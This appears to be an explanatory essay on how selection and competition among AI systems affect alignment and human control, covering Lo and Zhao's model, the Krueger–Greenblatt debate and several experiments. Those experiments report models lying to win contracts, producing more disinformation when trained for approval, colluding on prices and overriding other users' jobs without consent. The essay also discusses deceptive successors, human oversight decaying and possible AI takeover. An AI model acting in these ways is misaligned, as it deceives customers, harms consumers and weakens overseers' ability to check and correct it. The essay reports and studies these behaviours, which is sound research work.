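Butler's argument is missing a step. AI systems as a group may need healthy people, but no lineage gains an advantage by keeping people healthy unless people favour that lineage in return. Suppose one lineage runs a public health service and another puts all its resources into copying itself. A healthier population can supply more engineers, who repair both lineages after a failure. Only the first lineage used resources on the service, so the second grows faster. In the formula, if people help at random, the aligned share is zero however much help they give.

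People can also reward aligned copies in normal times, for example with data, chips or money. Lo and Zhao write B for this reward as a fraction of a copy's normal earnings. If rB is at least c, the reward offsets the cost of aligned behaviour without any insurance, and selection favours a lineage in which every copy is aligned. With 95 per cent accuracy and a cost of 10 per cent, a reward of about 11 per cent is enough.

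This comes close to what Cowen asked for. Customers already pay for most of the useful things AI systems do, so the 20 per cent figure applies only to useful things that nobody pays for. But a customer's payment counts as accurate targeting only if what pleases the customer is also good for people in general. Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument similarly depends on people choosing well which systems to copy. People could penalise self-directed systems instead, but when they can't evaluate behaviour perfectly, penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply.

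### When AI systems need less help

An AI lineage could also spend money on repairing itself. Lo and Zhao compare aligned behaviour and self-repair by how many copies each brings back after a failure per unit of earnings spent. Aligned behaviour brings back r × hH/c copies, which comes to 9 if s is 0.95, c is 0.10 and a restored copy counts as one. If self-repair brings back 8, selection favours spending on people and none on self-repair. If it brings back 10, selection favours spending on self-repair and none on people. A modest improvement in backup technology could therefore end aligned behaviour completely, whereas free self-repair would reduce it gradually.

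The incentive can vanish without any new technology. Suppose the engineers who repair AI systems can do only a fixed amount of work, and each copy is 3 per cent as good at restoring itself as people are at restoring it. If the number of copies grows tenfold, each gets a tenth of the human help, and hA/hH rises from 0.03 to 0.3, which is past the point at which aligned behaviour disappears. This does not apply to repairs that every copy can use at once, such as a software patch, which Lo and Zhao treat separately.

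### Who does the checking?

All this assumes that somebody checks which AI systems help people. Checking takes time and money, but everyone benefits from better AI, including people who never checked. Each person would therefore rather leave the checking to others, which economists call free riding.

Lo and Zhao model this by dividing people into those who check AI systems and those who help them at random. Checkers are assumed never to make mistakes, and everyone else is right half the time. Selection among AI systems does not favour alignment until average accuracy reaches 0.855, which requires about 71 per cent of people to check. Below that level, checkers get no benefit from their effort. Above it, people who don't check get the same benefits without the effort, so the number of checkers still falls.

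The result is less bleak if checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves. Checking can then spread to the whole population, but only if enough people check at the start. As more people check, AI systems gain more by helping them, which raises the private reward for checking. If too few people check at the start, the same feedback lowers that reward and checking declines.

In practice, checking often does protect the person who does it. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model users who deal with a developer repeatedly and can pay to see whether its AI system is safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe system is worth 4 per round to a user and an unsafe one costs the user 4. They meet for ten rounds, and checking costs 0.5 per round. Averaged over the ten rounds, users get:

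| | Safe system | Unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| User who never checks | 4 | −4 |
| User who checks, and drops an unsafe system after one round | 3.5 | −0.9 |

Users are better off checking developers if more than about 14 per cent of them sell unsafe systems, and better off trusting them all if fewer do. But once most users trust every developer, developers can save money by dropping safety measures.

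Users can reduce this problem by checking a new developer closely and an old one only occasionally. Bashir and colleagues found three lasting outcomes: users avoid AI while developers offer unsafe systems, users widely adopt unsafe systems, or users widely adopt safe ones. Safe adoption requires that penalties exceed the cost of safety and that checking is easy enough for users to keep doing it at least occasionally. The model does not eliminate free riding, but it suggests that developers could help by publishing clear test results, which make checking easier for every customer at once.

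Specialists could also check developers on everyone's behalf. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models commentators who can investigate developers and so act as a soft form of regulation. A journalist who finds a dangerous fault can warn a million users with one investigation. But most of those users will hear the warning without buying the newspaper, so the investigation still needs funding.

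People must also be able to manage without the systems they are judging. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao apply their insurance argument to human skills. They assume that only people who have kept up their own skills can get by when AI fails. If AI fails in one human generation out of ten, and keeping up the skills reduces growth by 30 per cent in normal times, selection favours a mix in which about a third of people keep them. As failures become rarer, that share falls, and so does people's capacity to restrict AI. Lo and Zhao liken this to gradual disempowerment. Engineers are right to make AI more reliable, but the model implies that doing so removes people's reason to keep skills they may need later.

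### Some alignment, but not enough

Selection among AI systems favours the share of aligned activity that makes an AI lineage grow fastest, which may be smaller than the share people need. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity speeds up human population growth, that self-directed activity slows it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. If the effects can increase without limit, the share people need is h / (h + b), where h is the harm from one unit of self-directed activity and b is the benefit from one unit of aligned activity.

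If the harm and the benefit are equal, at least half of all AI activity must be aligned. A share of 20 per cent is enough only if the benefit is at least four times the harm. With a share of 4 per cent, the benefit must be at least 24 times the harm. AI systems could therefore keep doing some good indefinitely while the human population shrinks to nothing.

That ending requires AI systems that can outgrow humans without human help. If they can't restore themselves at all, the model rules out human extinction. As the human population shrinks, it does less repair, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. The AI systems' harmful influence then fades and people recover, though they may still go through long declines.

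When AI systems can partly restore themselves, chance may determine the outcome. In one set of simulations, a larger human population repairs AI systems better. This raises the aligned share, which helps the human population grow. But the AI population is also growing, and the harm from its self-directed activity grows with it. People need the aligned share to reach 32 per cent before this harm overtakes them.

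Every run began with the same populations and rules, and only the timing of failures differed. In one run, five failures in the first human generation held the AI population back. Human numbers rose, and the aligned share passed 32 per cent in the fourth generation. In another, only one failure occurred in the first generation. The AI population grew too quickly, and the human population went into a self-reinforcing decline. Across 1,000 runs, people won this race within ten human generations in 52 per cent of cases. They won because frequent failures, which a developer would try to prevent, slowed the AI population's growth.

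The figure of 52 per cent shows that luck can decide the outcome under one set of assumptions. It is not a forecast, and other assumptions would give people much better or worse odds. Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose, with no self-repair and no rewards in normal times. The aligned share was high enough for people in only 2.4 per cent of them. When they assumed more frequent failures, more accurate targeting, cheaper aligned behaviour and a lower required share, the figure rose to 99.7 per cent. Adding rewards in normal times equal to 20 per cent of a copy's earnings was enough on its own to raise it from 2.4 to 36.4 per cent. The percentages are a poor guide to the real world, but the comparison suggests that people shouldn't wait for a crash to reward the AI systems that help them.

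### How far to trust the model

Nobody has estimated the model's main quantities from data. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they have no record of the failures they describe, in which every copy of a system disappears unless someone restores it. Ordinary outages don't qualify, because the weights survive in storage. The results also depend on how long a cycle lasts. If aligned behaviour costs a tenth of each cycle's earnings and the probability of failure is 2 per cent per year, the ceiling on alignment (p/c) is 20 per cent when a cycle takes a year. When a cycle takes three months, p falls to about 0.5 per cent and the ceiling falls to 5 per cent.

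The model also assumes that copies of the same system act independently, although they share the same weights and may well respond to a situation in the same way. If all of them always acted alike, a lineage could not spread its risk. With the values used above and no self-repair, selection would then favour full alignment if people directed their help with more than about 99.4 per cent accuracy, and no alignment otherwise. At 95 per cent accuracy, the favoured level of alignment would therefore be zero instead of 15 per cent.

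In the main model, each lineage also has a fixed tendency to behave in an aligned way, and selection only changes how common each lineage is. That change can be very slow. When Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after people stop controlling which systems get copied, the population took between 12 and 45 human generations to come close to its long-run mix, whereas developers can retrain a model in months. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a companion paper, shows that selection alone can take arbitrarily long when the best type starts out rare, but lineages that learn and pass on what they learn don't have to wait for a rare type to spread.

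Learning could make people's responses more effective, because a system could learn aligned behaviour directly from the people who reward it. In the model of Brennan and colleagues, an agent counts which behaviours its environment has rewarded and acts accordingly. Suppose that people have rewarded it 80 times for following a rule and 20 times for putting its task first. If its developer then rewards only putting the task first, the two counts will be equal after 60 rounds. If people had given it ten times as many rewards in the same proportion, this would take 600 rounds. But if the agent remembers only its latest 100 cases, fewer than 40 rounds are enough, however long people trained it before. A built-in prohibition would survive this training, even if it were mistaken.

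AI systems may also design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) assumes that they do, and that people decide only how much computing power each design gets. Success need not increase over time, because a good system may design bad successors. Harris proves that success rises to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of copying itself exactly. But if fooling human judges adds to a system's success, selection favours deception as well as ability. Harris proposes judging systems by well-defined computational tasks instead. That might work for mathematics or programming, but no such task measures whether a system has been good for people in general.

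Lo and Zhao's model represents humans more crudely than it represents AI systems. It measures how well people are doing by population growth, so Japan today would count as doing badly. A growing population would count as doing well even if it had no say in how AI systems run the economy, which Bales would call disenfranchisement. People in the model stop checking AI systems because those who check leave fewer descendants, whereas real people can stop within a week because checking is dull, and can start again after a scandal.

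The model also has no firms, laws or governments. After a failure, a company would normally restart whichever AI system earned it the most money, so the accuracy of human help would depend on how closely revenue followed the public good. Ely and Szentes include firms and prices, and in their model the firms end up producing nothing for people because buyers can't see small faults. Governments could improve on both results. A tax that paid for inspectors would make free riders contribute, and a rule that gave public contracts only to systems that passed inspection would reward aligned behaviour in normal times. The inspectors would still have to be right often enough and stay independent of the companies they inspected.

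## Does keeping humans in charge carry a lasting competitive cost?

In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI system that helps people gives up part of its earnings in every cycle. A company that keeps humans in charge of its AI may face a similar cost. David Krueger, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects the cost to last as long as the competition does. Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks owners can keep control, expects a one-time cost, after which companies compete on nearly equal terms. Greenblatt called this a crux of their disagreement.

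### Two teams

In an online exchange, Krueger made his case to Greenblatt with a hypothetical contest between two teams of humans and AI systems. The teams compete for power, and only the one with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A's humans ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by then. Team B's humans ask for the same thing, but only in ways that ensure they stay in charge. Krueger predicts that team A will survive but its humans will no longer be in power.

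Team A's AI hasn't disobeyed anyone. Like the agent in Hendrycks's story that was told only not to get caught, it has all of its rival's options and more. Team B must be "sure", so it has the added burden of gathering evidence that its AI can be trusted.

Krueger expects such evidence to stay extremely expensive, even if developers learn to build AI that does what its user intends. Such an AI might truthfully tell its user that it can build a successor that will beat the competition and has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned with the user. Krueger thinks people will probably still accept offers like this. After seven accepted offers, the chance that every successor was aligned is about 48 per cent (0.9 to the power of 7). By then, a user who refused the first offer may have lost to someone who accepted.

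Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive the contest, and whether B would fall further behind every week or only once. He also suggested that B's humans could ask their AI for as much power as they can expect to get, without requiring a guarantee. Their AI could then take the same risks as A's whenever the likely gain was worth it.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Greenblatt's reply relies on an idea from Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). If one AI system finds a good way to gain influence, people whose own AI is aligned with them can use the same method. For example, if Team A's AI builds chip factories and reinvests every dollar, Team B's AI can do the same, and B's humans need only decide how the gains are eventually used.

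In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between who does the work and whose values direct it. When parents hire a security guard, the guard does the work, but the parents' care for their children directs it. Carlsmith is confident that human workers will be hopelessly uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough, but human values could still direct the work.

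One critic of Christiano's assumption objected that an AI system that respects its owners' immediate wishes will drop a subtle plan if they don't understand it and say no, whereas an unaligned rival will carry it out. Christiano allowed for some loss. Suppose that an unaligned AI holds 1 per cent of the world's resources and spends all of it on long-term influence, while humans hold 99 per cent and spend only a tenth of theirs that way. The AI then ends up with nearly 10 per cent of the influence, though this happens only once.

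Greenblatt used a numerical example to show what a one-time loss might look like. Two AI companies are in a winner-take-all race. Company A doesn't care whether humans keep control, but company B does. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If B already knows how to align its AI with its own people, it loses almost no time and wins about half the races.

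If B doesn't know how, it spends one month on safety work that A skips. It then wins the race only if its lead was more than a month, which is true for 2 of the 6 months in the range. The safety work has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, and if it fails, B's humans lose control even if B finishes first. Their chance of ending up in charge is therefore 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, a third of what it would have been with no delay.

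That is a heavy loss, but Greenblatt expects B to suffer it only once, because AI systems that want to keep humans in power would help align the next ones. On Krueger's view, the loss can recur. If a second generation of AI needs another month and carries the same risk, B must start more than two months ahead and succeed twice, so its chance is 1/6 × 1/4, or about 4 per cent. With a third generation, even the largest possible lead is too small.

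### One loss or a loss every year

The table uses invented rates to illustrate why duration matters so much, and it is not a forecast. Two rivals start with equal resources, and each figure is the share of their combined resources held by the one that keeps humans in charge.

| Years | One-time loss of 20% | Growth 5 percentage points a year slower | Growth 5 points slower for 10 years, then equal |
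|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 44% | 38% | 38% |
| 20 | 44% | 27% | 38% |
| 50 | 44% | 8% | 38% |
| 100 | 44% | under 1% | 38% |

In less than five years, the growth gap does more damage than the one-time loss. But if the gap closes after a decade, the slower rival keeps a large share permanently, so the argument is partly about how long the gap lasts.

How far a recurring cost sets a company back depends on how much of its earnings the cost takes. Suppose two companies start at the same size and each would grow by 30 per cent a year by reinvesting all its earnings. If one spends 1 per cent of its earnings on oversight, its growth falls to 29.7 per cent, and after a century it still has 44 per cent of their combined assets. If it spends 20 per cent, its growth falls to 24 per cent, and its share is down to 28 per cent after only 20 years.

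In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written soon after the release of ChatGPT, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, considered whether alignment would be a one-time or a recurring expense. Developers might pay once to discover a method that works for every later model, or they might have to pay for new alignment work with each generation. Even a recurring expense could be affordable. If the work would normally cost 1 per cent of a new model's development budget, and safety precautions made it eleven times as expensive, it would still come to only 11 per cent. Leike warns that if models also perform worse as a result, and each generation loses more performance than the one before, the losses compound.

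Keeping humans in charge might remain a competitive disadvantage even after developers have solved alignment in the technical sense. Carlsmith points out that people may refuse to lie or to make others suffer, and have fragile bodies to protect, while a rival may have neither limit. He also imagines "locusts", which want only to grow and consume. They would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner, and anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would have to give that up to copy them. Nobody could negotiate a slower pace with them either, because speed is what they want. Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. The locusts are an example of how it could fail, but companies run for shareholders are different because shareholders eventually want to spend the money.

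### What safety training costs a model

Most measurements cover safety training, which makes a model follow its developer's rules. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to subtract a model's benchmark score after safety training from its score before.

Alignment methods vary widely in how they affect a model's abilities. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment cut one small model's score on school maths problems from 82.2 to 65.5, but another's only from 57.0 to 54.7. Both models became more truthful, and their general knowledge scores moved by about two points or less. *QA-LIGN* (2025) describes a safety method that raised accuracy on the same maths test by about 4 per cent. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general abilities from adding synthetic texts about AI to a model's original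 training data.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) is more pessimistic. It defines the "safety tax" as a sacrifice that safety training inevitably brings, and cites an experiment in which a reasoning model lost more ability the safer it became. Known remedies reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. "Inevitably" is too strong, given the gains in *QA-LIGN*. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes, more carefully, that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume a loss.

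None of these tests followed a developer from one generation of models to the next, so they measure how much performance is lost but not how long the loss lasts. A developer whose models each score two points lower stays two points behind. It falls further behind only if the weaker model also slows down work on its successor, which becomes more likely as AI does more of that work.

Whether alignment helps a product compete also depends on whom it serves. Leike reports that people preferred OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained to follow their instructions, to a model more than 100 times its size without that training. Rules that protect other people may not attract customers in the same way. More people adopted the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney than OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which had stricter safeguards, although Leike notes that the products differed in other ways. He thought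 that even a 10 per cent loss of performance might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch suppliers.

Developers may also choose a model because it is easier to supervise. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a second system can search these steps for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one and is easier to monitor. The developer must pay for extra computing on every answer, so the cost recurs here, though it may stay small. OpenAI did not report how much longer customers wait.

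### Paying overseers and waiting for them

Human oversight adds wages and takes time, and one burden can be much larger than the other. Suppose a person costs $5,000 a month and an AI worker $1,000. A company with 500 AI workers and one human overseer would then pay $505,000 a month instead of $500,000, or 1 per cent more.

A person's cost relative to an AI worker's matters more than the wage itself. A participant in the exchange between Krueger and Greenblatt compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month, with a person costing $5,000 and an AI worker $1,000. One company employs a person and five AI workers, and the other employs ten AI workers. If everyone produces the same amount, the second company makes 10 units for every 6 from the first, and investors will prefer it. This shows why companies would stop employing people as workers, which Greenblatt accepts. But because the person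 in the example does an ordinary job, it is little help in estimating the cost of keeping a few people in charge.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much human review 16 AI systems needed when auditing patient records. In each of 750 audits, the system answered a question, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a scan, and stated its confidence. Cases below a chosen level of confidence went to a human reviewer. Two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To reach 76 per cent reliability, the first needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its cases and the second only 29.6 per cent, because the second system's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

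Even at the lower figure, 500 AI workers need far more than one overseer. If a person takes as long to review a case as the AI spends on the whole case, 500 AI workers need 148 reviewers, which more than doubles the cost. If a review takes a tenth as long, about 15 reviewers are enough, which adds 15 per cent to the cost. Better AI could reduce the need for review by making fewer mistakes and by estimating more accurately when it might have made one.

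Delay is harder to reduce. A project of 100 steps, each taking an AI worker ten minutes, finishes in about 17 hours if the AI works without a break. If it waits four hours for approval after every step, the project takes more than 17 days, even though the overseer may spend only a minute on each approval. A single approval for the whole project adds four hours, making it about a quarter longer. The AI can do other work while it waits, which saves money, but the customer still gets the result late.

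Krueger was describing this kind of delay when he wrote that, once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, spending hours or weeks on a human one would be "organizational suicide". In Greenblatt's version of human control, people decide only what the gains are for, which avoids most of the waiting. But this version works only if the owners' AI can be trusted, and Krueger expects that requirement to create the lasting competitive disadvantage.

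Many companies still accept the delays that human oversight causes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, of which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. One reason is that an agent working with a person can do better than an agent alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems where this happened: Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI. This advantage disappears as agents stop making mistakes that people can correct, so today's figures are weak evidence about later competition.

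People can also oversee AI without approving every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a finding by Anthropic that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Overseeing an agent this way delays it only when something looks wrong to the user. This supports Greenblatt's view, as long as the user can still tell when something is wrong.

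### Can people keep up?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a reason to expect the competitive disadvantage of keeping humans in charge to grow. More computing power makes it cheaper to automate a task, but checking the result takes human time, which is limited. In the paper's model, an AI system's alignment with human intentions rises with the effort people put into safety and with what the system absorbs from human data. It falls in proportion to the gap between what AI can do and what people can check. To use invented figures, if effort and data together add 3 points of alignment a year and each unit of the gap removes 1, alignment stays constant when the gap is 3. If the gap grows to 5, people must add 2 more points a year to keep it constant. The experts who could do that extra work are the same people a company needs to improve its product.

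The supply of experts may also shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, and companies are automating that work first. AI could check AI instead, but Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built like the system it checks will miss the same mistakes. Greenblatt's optimism depends on AI checkers good enough to catch them. The Catalini paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often such systems make the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues also expect better inspection tools and simulated practice for experts to lower the cost of checking, so their equations allow either outcome.

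*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how working with AI agents can weaken human oversight. Agents produce plans and results faster than people can review them. Users who must approve one request after another stop reading closely, and people who rely on automation for long periods lose the skills they would need to spot an error. Low oversight costs are therefore hard to interpret. If a company's reviewers now need ten seconds per case instead of ten minutes, the AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking carefully.

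### The measurement that would decide

To settle the question, researchers would have to compare companies' growth rates over several generations of AI. They could follow similar companies that sell the same service using the same models. In some, people would approve important actions. In others, people would only set the goals and decide what to do with the profits, as Greenblatt proposes. In the rest, AI systems would run the business without either check. If the companies under human control fall behind once and then grow as fast as the others, the disadvantage is a one-time loss. If they are still growing five percentage points more slowly after three or four generations, Krueger is right about how long the disadvantage lasts.

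The researchers would also have to check that humans were really in charge. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject an agent's suggestions. Testers would also slip in wrong proposals, blocking them before they do harm, to see whether reviewers notice. If reviewers approve everything, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy specifies. Companies that follow Greenblatt's plan need a different test, because their owners are asked to approve very little. The owners could order a change that would slow the business's growth, such as paying a large dividend or closing a profitable division, and the researchers could record whether the company made the change and how long it took.

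## What competition between AI agents has done in experiments and in the market

Following companies through several generations of AI would take years, but researchers can much more quickly test the narrower claim that competition gives AI systems traits nobody asked for. In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues tested this claim with a simulated market in which AI agents sold answers to arithmetic problems.

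### A market for arithmetic

Each run began with 20 agents that all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer, right or wrong. Agents started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. A new agent then replaced the bankrupt one, using an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude also wrote these altered copies. Its instruction was to rewrite the prompt "with variation" and did not mention the market.

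One market charged only for wrong answers, at 500 units each, and the other charged only for output length, at one unit per token (a word or part of a word). A third, neutral condition had no payments. Each round, altered copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced two randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
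|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Output length charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and answer length had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model rather than the market. Nobody in the second market paid specifically for wrong answers, but long answers bankrupted agents, and the prompts that encouraged written working disappeared with them. Late prompts in that market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market included "Double-check your calculations".

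The agents could not have planned any of this, because they had no memory, got no feedback and never learned that they could go bankrupt. Each agent's prompt stayed the same, so no single agent adapted. An agent that used 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth round, whereas one that used fewer than 100 made a profit and could be copied. In eight of the ten runs of this market, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

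The neutral condition also helps separate the effect of selection from other changes. Accuracy rose there from 38 to 67 per cent without any selection. Chance could explain the rise, since there were only ten runs, but Claude may also tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. The second term of the Price equation covers this kind of change, which happens during copying. Compared with the neutral condition, selection added about 27 points of accuracy where errors were fined and removed about 57 where there was a charge for length. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), that had no neutral condition. For ten generations, agents played a game about giving to others, and the more successful half of each generation survived to advise newcomers. Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and showed no reliable trend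 with Gemini 1.5, but the way agents passed on their strategies may have caused those changes.

Few real customers would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times in ten. The result matters more for work that buyers can't easily check, such as a summary of a long contract. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that priced both traits, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose buyers charge for length and also fine errors, at the same rates as before. An agent with the final averages of the first market would lose about 373 units a round, and one with the averages of the second about 510, so the accurate agent would last longer. If buyers caught only half of the errors, the losses would be about 358 and 285, and the inaccurate agent would last longer. The accurate agent has the advantage only if buyers catch more than about two errors in three. (Lo and Zhao's model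 has a similar threshold for how accurately people must direct their help.)

### Winning over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the models' weights instead of their prompts. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two messages about each item, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the model to stay truthful throughout.

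GPT-4o then checked messages about new items for several kinds of misconduct. These are the rates before and after the second version of the training:

| Misconduct | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
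| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Most of the rates rose, but from a low level. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, is for Qwen, whose posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. One of these posts put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the original report said at least 78. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation than before.

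It is also uncertain whether the falsehoods persuaded the audience. Under the simpler training, Qwen's false sales claims rose by more than half, yet its pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.08 per cent of the time. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by biography, false sales claims and populism rose again, but campaign disinformation did not change on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly. They also did not train a model on randomly chosen messages, which would have been the equivalent of Pilgrim's neutral condition, so some of the increase may come from training a model on its own writing.

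The gains in popularity carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. But these people only read the pitches. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, with no basis in the product description, and a customer who bought the case for that reason might find out and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could punish fabrication in this way. They also point out that AI agents may soon do much of the buying, and a simulated audience would then closely resemble the real one.

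Developers can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune an OpenAI model on election material, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable limit on training models to make sales or attract attention on social media.

### Bids that nobody checks

The false claims in El and Zou's experiment were a side effect, but in *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) set up a contest in which lying was an obvious way to win. Two agents bid for a contract from a client who hears their claims but can't see their real costs and abilities. In one scenario, the client has a tight budget and a strict deadline. One bidder is cheap but too slow, and the other is fast but too expensive, so each has something to hide. GPT-4o plays both the client and an auditor who checks every statement against the bidder's private file.

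Ying and colleagues tested six models in 50 scenarios where, after a session, one bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The results below are for bidders whose instructions neither allowed nor prohibited lying.

| Model | Contracts won, before → after rewriting | Turns containing a falsehood, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
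| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |

Every model lied more and won more often after the rewrite. But the models had lied in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before it, so competition added to lying that was already common. The increase in contracts won is hard to interpret, because most contracts in the first round of single pitches went to neither bidder, although the client had instructions to pick one.

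Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term from biology for a strategy that a rare alternative cannot displace once a whole population uses it. They did not test this, since their "evolution" is a single rewrite by a single agent, with no population or copying.

They also gave some agents advice before the rewrite, in a smaller test with ten scenarios where lying was allowed. Gemini won every contract after advice to be honest, though it still said something false in roughly 40 per cent of its turns. Advice to deceive produced strategies that worked better in new scenarios. In nine of these, Qwen won every contract with a deceptive strategy and 67 per cent with one developed under the advice to be honest. This makes sense because a false promise to meet the deadline suits almost any contract, while an honest bidder has to find a real strength that matters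 to the client.

However, bidders in the arena face no penalty for false promises, because the client never learns whether the winner delivered and no bidder has a reputation to lose. Real clients can refuse to pay, sue or warn others. The results therefore apply best to one-off deals in which the buyer cannot judge the work even afterwards.

### Rivals that stop competing

In the two-firm game, both firms lose by competing, and customers may lose too. Sellers that learn to cooperate can avoid this loss at their customers' expense. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two GPT-5.2 agents set prices against each other for 30 rounds in each of four markets. Each agent saw the other's prices but not its costs or profits, and they could not exchange messages. Another model then studied the records and rewrote a page of strategic advice that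 both agents received. Tian repeated this three times.

Tian compared the sellers' prices with a theoretical competitive price, which is a game-theoretic equilibrium, and a theoretical monopoly price, which a single owner of both products would charge. The sellers priced above the competitive level even before they received any advice. Three revisions of the advice made no significant difference to their total profit, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to what it would earn under a monopoly. By then the advice included following a rival's price rises while keeping a steady discount, and avoiding identical prices.

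The evidence that the advice improved coordination is weak. A difference as large as the one between the first and last versions would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and it was the only significant result among several comparisons. Both sellers also took the same advice from a model that saw both sets of records and aimed for their combined profit. The sellers' behaviour before any advice is more worrying, because each had only been told to maximise its own user's profit, and an antitrust authority looking for an agreement would find none.

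### Agents with different owners

People may also get poor results from agents that faithfully serve them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of several users an agent and had the agents share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared the result with that of a single agent acting for everyone. They ran 77 scenarios with up to five models. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

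| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for all users | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of changes included, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with patients' details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

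In a fourth setting, where assistants arranged group meals and trips, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had already committed the group before reading it.

Larger teams did worse partly because agents stopped taking part. When four users shared the computing budget, 66 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's agents took any action, compared with 10 per cent when sixteen users shared it. The OpenAI and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per session, while Opus 5 never did. Sessions with such interference usually produced more total value, so a company that chose its agents by total output might favour the ones that override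 other people's work.

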